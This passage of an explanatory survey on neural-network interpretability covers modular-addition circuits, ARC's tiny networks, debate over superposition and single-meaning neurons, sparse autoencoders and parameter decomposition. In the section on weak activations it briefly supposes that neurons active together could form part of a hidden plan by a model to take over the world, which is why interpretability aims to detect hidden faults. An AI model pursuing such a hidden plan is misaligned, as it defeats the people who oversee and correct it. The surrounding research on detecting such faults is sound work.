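Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention lay between the two designs. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers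 along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the paper leaves most of these unexplained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. Clock and Pizza are similar in that both favour the candidate $c$ that makes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ largest. Whether they count as one procedure or two depends on what the interpretation is for. The shared description explains why the answers are right, but only the detailed descriptions predict which sums would fail if the network lost some of its circles.

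### When the tool doesn't fit

The Fourier transform was the right tool for addition, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of networks that learn other mathematical operations, notes that it is specific to that task. Even in networks that multiply modulo 113, researchers who applied the transform found nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm.

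*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the choice of transform. Every whole number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. If a researcher arranges the numbers by exponent and uses a transform that suits this order, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Its parameters were the same under both transforms, so a network can look unreadable just because nobody has tried the right tool yet.

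### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

If size were the main obstacle, much smaller networks should be easy to interpret. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has mostly studied the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 0.3, 1.2, 0.7, this is the third position. In Python, the task can be written as `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])`.

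These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a few activations after each number, always with the same parameters.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC sets an unusually strict standard for explanations. Someone who understands why a network gets 95.3% of lists right should be able to estimate that figure by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on sample lists. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computing. (Compact proofs, which derive a guaranteed level of accuracy from a network's parameters, are a related idea.) For a full understanding, ARC also measures, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation has to take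 for granted and whatever it leaves unexplained. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

The network with 10 parameters meets this standard. It takes only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the network's two scores is linear in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, checking the parameters shows that the network is always right. In the other two, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network is wrong on a sliver of inputs. The size of this sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks come to about 40 bits.

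Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the one with 432 parameters, this kind of checking was not feasible, so the researchers looked for features in its 16 neurons.

One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number has raised that maximum. After the network has read 0.3 and 1.2, these two activations are about 0.3 and 0.9. Three more neurons combine them into features such as the largest number so far, excluding the second-to-last number read. Such features are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. ARC also built a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the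 ten positions left out in turn, and it gets 99% of lists right.

But ARC wanted to explain the trained network, not the 22-neuron one it built by hand. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to the neurons in its design. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the network's accuracy based on its parameters. It says producing one would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as an open challenge.

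This network has about 1/500 as many parameters as the one that adds modulo 113. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Nanda and colleagues tested their account with ablations and didn't try to meet ARC's standard. But they could describe 433 of 512 neurons with one kind of formula, while ARC could describe 5 of 16. The addition network is easier to interpret because it repeats the same procedure at five frequencies and mathematicians had already studied waves of this kind for two centuries.

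### The labour for each procedure

Much of the difficulty appears even in small networks. To interpret a network trained on modular addition, researchers had to find a suitable transform, trace the waves through each part of the network, decide what to ignore, and design ablations that could have proved them wrong. Nanda and colleagues say this took a lot of manual work, even though the network does only one thing. Other toy networks need their own investigations. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a toy network each month as a challenge, including one that only counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten.

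A larger network multiplies this work. If each procedure took one researcher a week, a million procedures would take about 19,000 years, or 19 years for a thousand researchers. The total could be lower if many procedures are near-copies, as the five frequencies are, or if software can do some of the work, as it already does when it extracts programs from certain small networks. It could also be much higher, because this calculation leaves out the work of finding where each procedure begins and ends and how the procedures affect one another.

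## Whether a neuron has one meaning

The software that runs a network computes each neuron separately, so neurons are the obvious parts to interpret first. If every neuron had one meaning, researchers could label them one at a time, as a reverse engineer labels a program's variables. The 2020 article *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron that seemed to have more than one meaning.

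Neuron 4e:55 is part of InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise objects in photographs. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out whether these had something in common, Olah and colleagues used a computer to adjust images until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so they concluded that the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

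Olah and colleagues also suggested how this could come about. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from their windows, wheels and bodies. The next layer seemed to spread this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement the researchers called superposition. Sharing neurons in this way would let the network use fewer of them overall. Because a photograph rarely shows a car and a dog in the same place, later layers could usually distinguish which of the two had activated the shared neurons.

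Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons researchers observe, but neurons can look polysemantic without it. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features, cats and cars. Cats give both neurons an activation of 0.71, while cars give one neuron 0.71 and the other −0.71. Both neurons look polysemantic, but superposition requires more features than neurons, and this network has two of each. The two features are also at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other.

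### Five features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so two neurons can hold more than two features only if the directions overlap. Five features, for example, can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart:

$$v_i = (\cos 72^\circ i,\ \sin 72^\circ i), \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$, the two neurons' activations are the coordinates of the point $h = \sum_i x_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

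$$v_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cos\big(72^\circ (i-j)\big)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. At full strength, each neighbouring feature adds cos 72° (about 0.31), and each of the two features further away adds cos 144° (about −0.81). The table shows the readings for five made-up features, in order round the pentagon.

| Feature | Reading when only cats are present | Reading when cats and rain are present |
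|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Tax | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Rain | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chess | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Bread | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only cats are present, the later layer can subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero, as a ReLU neuron does. This leaves only the reading for cats. When cats and rain are both present, the same steps remove both and leave a reading for tax, which isn't present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

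Such errors matter less if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain two or more. If each is present 1% of the time, only about one input in a thousand contains two or more. A network that kept its features at right angles would avoid these errors, but it could represent only two of the five.

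This arrangement would produce polysemantic neurons. The neuron that holds the horizontal coordinate has an activation of 1 for cats and 0.31 for both tax and bread, so someone who studied only this neuron would find that it activates for three unrelated topics.

### Whether training produces superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks to see whether they would arrive at arrangements like the pentagon. One network had to compress five numbers, each representing a feature, into two and then reconstruct the original five:

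$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions of the five features, multiplying by $W^\top$ computes the dot products, and $b$ shifts each reading up or down. Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error, weighting some features more heavily than others. The researchers then varied how often each feature was absent.

| How often each feature was absent | What the network learned |
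|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features at right angles, and nothing for the other three |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | All five features, in a pentagon |

When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, about 8% of inputs still contain two or more features. The errors on those inputs evidently increased the network's loss less than leaving out three features would have. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) summarizes this and related experiments as showing that the most common and important features tend to have their own dimension or neuron, while rarer or less important ones share.

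Elhage and colleagues chose the features and gave the network too little room for them. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition under these conditions, but a language model may not meet them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports neurons of both kinds in language models. One responded specifically to French text, and another to six unrelated phrases.

### How many features could fit

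A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another. It has many more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-32B's residual stream. The chance that the dot product is further from zero than some limit $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that the space has room for at least about

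$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions of which no two overlap by more than $\varepsilon$. With a limit of 0.1, this gives about 360,000 directions in 5,120 dimensions. With a limit of 0.15, it gives about 3 trillion. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

Most of these features must still be absent at any one time, because small amounts of interference add up. If 50 other features are present at full strength and their directions are random, the total interference on a reading is typically about $\sqrt{50/5120}$, or 0.1. With 1,000 other features, it is about 0.44, nearly half the size of the signal.

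Computing with overlapping features takes a larger network than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved that for many tasks, a network that computes $m$ features in superposition needs at least on the order of $m \log m$ parameters and $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. The basic argument is that $m$ features can be rearranged in $m!$ ways, so specifying one arrangement takes about $m \log m$ bits, which the parameters have to hold. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ parameters, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

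For a million features, this limit is roughly 4,500 neurons, ignoring a constant factor. Adler and Shavit also showed how to build networks that come close to it. So a network could in principle compute with far more features than it has neurons, though not exponentially more. These results don't show whether trained networks do so.

### The cat and car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the interpretation he had helped introduce. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons rarely mix concepts arbitrarily and that researchers have misread the best-known examples.

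When Cammarata looked again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, he noticed a V shape in them, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames. The V shape is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers these extra cases, though it fits the furry legs less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

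Cammarata also rejects the evidence from the car circuit. Superposition would be useful only if a later neuron picked out the car signal from the combination of dog neurons, and he says that none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

In his view, most neurons that still look polysemantic are the result of what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on functions related to its original one during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair.

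The newsletter thezvi quotes a more striking case from the essay, in which a neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. In Base64, for example, "pro" becomes "cHJv". It is hard to dismiss this as a description made up to fit the examples, because the decoded text could easily have contained something else.

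Incomplete tools can also make a neuron seem to respond to more unrelated things than it does. One neuron responded to the Titanic and, apparently, to several unrelated things. In many of those other cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't detect because it analyzed only the text before each activation.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since the improved network was no larger, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original was hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a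 small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks responded to a lack of space by packing unrelated things into the same neuron, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons.

These results concern one family of image networks, and Cammarata judged most of the neurons himself, using AI tools. For language models, he relies mainly on counts of neurons that have a single function.

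### What the percentages count

The best-known of these counts is of neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two factors, and when the first is large, the second can still have either sign. The neuron can therefore add either its trained list of numbers or the negative of that list to the residual stream, so the two poles can serve different functions. With two poles per neuron, the model has 3,276,800 poles.

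Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. If the estimate is right for the whole model, that last group contains between about 65,000 and 131,000 poles. The share of whole neurons with a single meaning may be lower than 90%, because a neuron whose poles do two different jobs counts as two poles with one job each.

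Earlier counts gave a very different impression, but they measured different things.

| Count | Network | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A small one-layer language model | The median neuron's score on a scale that goes up to 14 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that count as interpretable on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
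| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

Cammarata himself started the OpenAI project, which had a language model describe each neuron and then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with a single clear meaning could fail this test if the description was poor. The new counts include any neuron with one main meaning, even if nobody can predict its activations exactly. As thezvi points out, the earlier 1.7% and the new 90% are therefore not directly comparable.

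The two results for GPT-2 XL are more informative because they describe the same network, whose 307,200 neurons haven't changed since 2023. The increase must therefore come from better tools, a more lenient standard or both. Chance explains little of it, since a random sample of 500 is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. But the published figures don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the standard.

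### How loose is "one meaning"?

Some people at OpenAI saw the essay as a historic advance, but several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of the neurons in the essay still look polysemantic to him.

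People can disagree about whether a neuron has one meaning. One of these neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when something bought cheaply works better than the expensive alternative. Someone who counts such an elaborate description as one meaning will find many more single-meaning neurons than someone who wants a meaning to fit in a word or two. The "iy" neuron is also hard to classify. Its history connects its three functions, but a researcher who labelled it "iy" would still be surprised when it responded to "do it yourself".

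Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. But he thinks the exact number matters little and the important question is why several things share a neuron. He says that when he looked more closely at the strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

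This reply answers part of the objection. If related things share a neuron, knowing one of its meanings helps a researcher guess the others, whereas under superposition it would not. But a researcher who already has the list of inputs can often find a link between them. A stricter test is to write the description first and then check it on new text.

On 10 November, Goodfire published such a test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Using these descriptions, another model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing strong activations with predictions based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neurons off. Some descriptions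 also made it possible to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is not very impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. "Places in the United States" would be a vague description of a neuron for Colorado, but it would still pick out the right text most of the time. Recovering the damage is a harder test, since it requires predictions for each token, and the 73% result suggests that the descriptions are good but incomplete.

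Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's activations without relying on a person to judge whether the inputs look similar. They trace which earlier neurons activate the neuron and which later neurons use its output, then group its activations by these connections and call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and their appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

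### What the weak activations do

Nanda also objects that even a good description can't guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, but someone who checked each neuron separately would see nothing alarming.

The companion paper gives some idea of how much the descriptions might miss. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the model's selected experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This is a small increase for such a large deletion, so researchers can learn a lot from the strong activations alone. But the weak activations do something useful, unlike the noise researchers deleted from the modular-addition network. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so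 it reveals little about rare behaviour, which matters most to someone searching for a hidden fault.

Those figures come from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have far more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many on each token as the smallest. Even if neurons have clearer meanings in larger models, a researcher has more of them to consider for each token.

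Cammarata is more optimistic about scale. He compares interpretation to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed makes the next one easier to place. If so, understanding a whole network could be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that studying neurons and their circuits might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels this highly speculative.

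### Judging a neuron by its output

Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons comes from looking at what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons add to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is also a check from outside Goodfire.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The neuron is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, John, and it makes the model more likely to produce "John" in both cases. The two topics have nothing else obvious in common, and an automatically generated description of what activates the neuron doesn't explain the combination. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic,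 although it can be described as having one job based on its effect on the output.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This shows that a neuron's effect on any one text is usually easy to describe. It does not show that a neuron has only one meaning, because the same neuron could add one concept in some texts and an unrelated concept in others.

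Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they use superposition. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A limited set of meaningful neurons can produce a huge number of combinations, just as a limited vocabulary can produce a huge number of sentences. A model could therefore store many facts without giving any neuron unrelated meanings.

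### Superposition outside the neurons

A network whose neurons have clear meanings could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in a well-trained model that uses nearly all its capacity. She expects this partly because she thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. She also cites a method for splitting a network's parameters into simple parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas superposition there would suggest more.

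Qwen3-32B supports this last point, since it has 320 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream they write to, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* is also more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons, because it compresses its features into two plain sums and applies ReLU only afterwards. The experiment may therefore be a reasonable guide to the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

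Researchers have not settled whether a neuron has one meaning. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still treats superposition in language models as a hypothesis. When most of the field expected neurons to be unreadable, researchers put much of their effort into methods that replace neurons with other units, such as the features a sparse autoencoder learns.

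## Splitting a network into learned parts

The sparse autoencoder, the most widely used of these methods, splits a network's activations into features. This gives a list of things the network represents, but not the procedures that compute them. A newer method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights, which carry out those procedures. Both methods return a list of parts for any network, so researchers also have to test whether the network actually uses those parts.

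### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations from one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

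Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to reduce this loss, averaged over activations from a large amount of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

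The pentagon described earlier, with its directions for cats, tax, rain, chess and bread, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the two activations are 2.00 and 0.05, which represent cats at strength 2 plus a little noise. Suppose each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is 1.5 times a feature's direction, every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −1.1, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

| Feature | Dot product with the activations | Times 1.5, minus 1.1 | After ReLU |
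|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Tax | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Rain | −1.59 | −3.48 | 0 |
| Chess | −1.65 | −3.57 | 0 |
| Bread | 0.57 | −0.24 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the cats direction by 1.90 and returns the activations 1.90 and 0. The squared error is 0.0125 and the penalty is 0.38, so the loss is about 0.39. The autoencoder could have reconstructed the activations perfectly with 1.98 of cats and 0.05 of tax, but the penalty would then have been 0.41, so training favours the imperfect reconstruction.

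The noise has disappeared, as intended, but the strength of cats has also dropped from 2.00 to 1.90. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage and describe several designs that avoid it. One of them, the top-k autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest of many thousands of feature activations, with $k$ often between 32 and 150. None of these designs labels the features, so a person or another language model still has to read the texts on which each feature is active and work out what they have in common.

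### The long lists of 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main commercial models. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages.

About 65% of the features in the longest list were dead, meaning they didn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic said that finding all of the model's features this way would take far more computing than training the model had taken.

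In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of its features were dead. But when the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as it would have after 10% of its training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for parameter decomposition.

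The share of dead features depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list several causes of dead features, including unlucky starting values, too heavy a penalty early in training, and other features that already cover the common patterns. The researchers also chose the lengths, 34 million and 16 million, in advance, so neither is an estimate of how many features the model had.

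### Why there is no natural number of features

Dead features are easy to remove from a list, but the live ones change with the list's length. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a short list has one feature that is active on "bank" in both its financial and geographical senses. A longer list might have one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. This is called feature splitting, and it helps here because it separates the two meanings.

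But an even longer list could split investment banks by country, because doing so can lower the autoencoder's loss. Suppose a text about a German bank activates a "German" feature and a "bank" feature, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "German bank" feature, pointing halfway between them, can represent the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which cuts the penalty by 29%. If the list has room, training may well add the combined feature even if the network never treats German banks differently from other banks.

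Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, such a method could have a separate feature for every example in its training data. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the features would describe only the data, not the network.

A general feature can also miss cases that a more specific feature covers. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short" because a feature for the word "short" is active instead. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who looked only at texts where the first feature was active would find that the label "starts with S" fit every example, and wouldn't notice the missing words.

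In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether any length of feature list is the right one by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller lists were incomplete. Others mostly duplicated features that were already there. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, so the longer lists contained compounds that could be split further.

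### Do the features belong to the network?

If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, training it again on the same activations should produce nearly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting values. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both lists. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This variation is a problem for anyone searching for rare faults.

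One fairly harmless explanation is that the network represents far more than 131,000 things, and each run finds a different selection of real features. Another possibility is that several different sets of features explain the same activations. In the pentagon, cats and rain together at full strength produce exactly the same activations as tax alone at strength 0.62. The autoencoder would represent these activations as tax because the penalty is lower, which would be wrong if the text was about cats and rain. The mathematical guarantees that a method like this will recover the true features require directions that hardly overlap, but the superposition hypothesis predicts overlap.

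Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, with five random seeds each. They compared each feature in one run with the most similar feature in another, and the average similarity was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because the measure is more lenient than counting shared features and each list had only about 4,000 entries for a small language model. But it does show that instability isn't equally bad for every method and list length. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Miller and others trained a language model together with its autoencoder and pushed the feature directions towards right angles to each other. This made the features easier to recover reliably, but it also changed the network.

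A more basic worry is that the features might come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of research language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

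One likely reason is that a random network still starts from the same list of numbers every time the word "bank" appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a "bank" feature, and the description "the word bank" is easy to check. When Heap and colleagues gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The same study found that features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in the random copies. The scores didn't reflect this difference. Autoencoders do seem to pick up something the network learned, but a good score for the descriptions isn't evidence of it. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing models had found clearer differences between trained and random networks, so the problem may depend on the model and the data.

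Improving an autoencoder on other measures of quality doesn't necessarily make its features easier to understand either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders trained on image networks. It scored features by how well a written description predicted their activations, and checked this score in a study with human participants. Standard measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another.

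Barez and colleagues recommend treating a list of features as one valid approximation rather than as the network's true features. On this view, sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring what a network might represent. Barez and colleagues suggest that researchers who already have a concept in mind search for it directly with labelled examples, which may be more reliable.

### Splitting the weights into parts

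Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show how a network gets from representing "bank" in one layer to representing "money" in the next. Researchers can use a transcoder to study this step, but a transcoder is a new function that imitates the MLP and may work differently from it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the argument for studying the weights instead. Training changes only the weights, so any procedure the network has learned must be in them.

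A weight matrix $W$ turns one list of activations, $x$, into another. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each part is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in $x$ and adds that amount of the direction $u_c$ to the output.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Here are two ways to split the same one:

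$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first way splits the matrix by columns. If $x$ holds the activations of two neurons, this gives each neuron its own part. Suppose that in practice the two activations are always either equal or opposite. The first way needs both parts for every input, but the second way needs only one. For the input (1, 1), the second way's first part gives the correct output, (4, 4), and its second part gives zero. So the best way to split the matrix depends on the inputs the network receives.

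The first version of the method stored every part as a full-size copy of the network's parameters. Splitting a model with 28 million parameters into 10,000 parts would have required storing 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced rank-one parts. A rank-one part of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes only 3,840 numbers to store, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million entries. A matrix can also have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can find procedures that work on features in superposition.

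Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire developed the version called adversarial parameter decomposition. It trains the parts to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The parts add up to the original weights |
| Minimal | As few parts as possible are necessary for any one input |
| Faithful to the mechanism | The necessary parts give the right output whichever other parts are present |
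| Simple | Each part contains as little computation as possible |

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single part. Making every part rank-one mostly meets this requirement, but not fully. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive or strongly negative, which resembles the two poles of a neuron. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a part is necessary. A part that is necessary at 500 positions adds about 4,480 to the penalty, while two parts that are each necessary at 250 positions add about 3,990 in total.

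### Removing parts in the worst possible way

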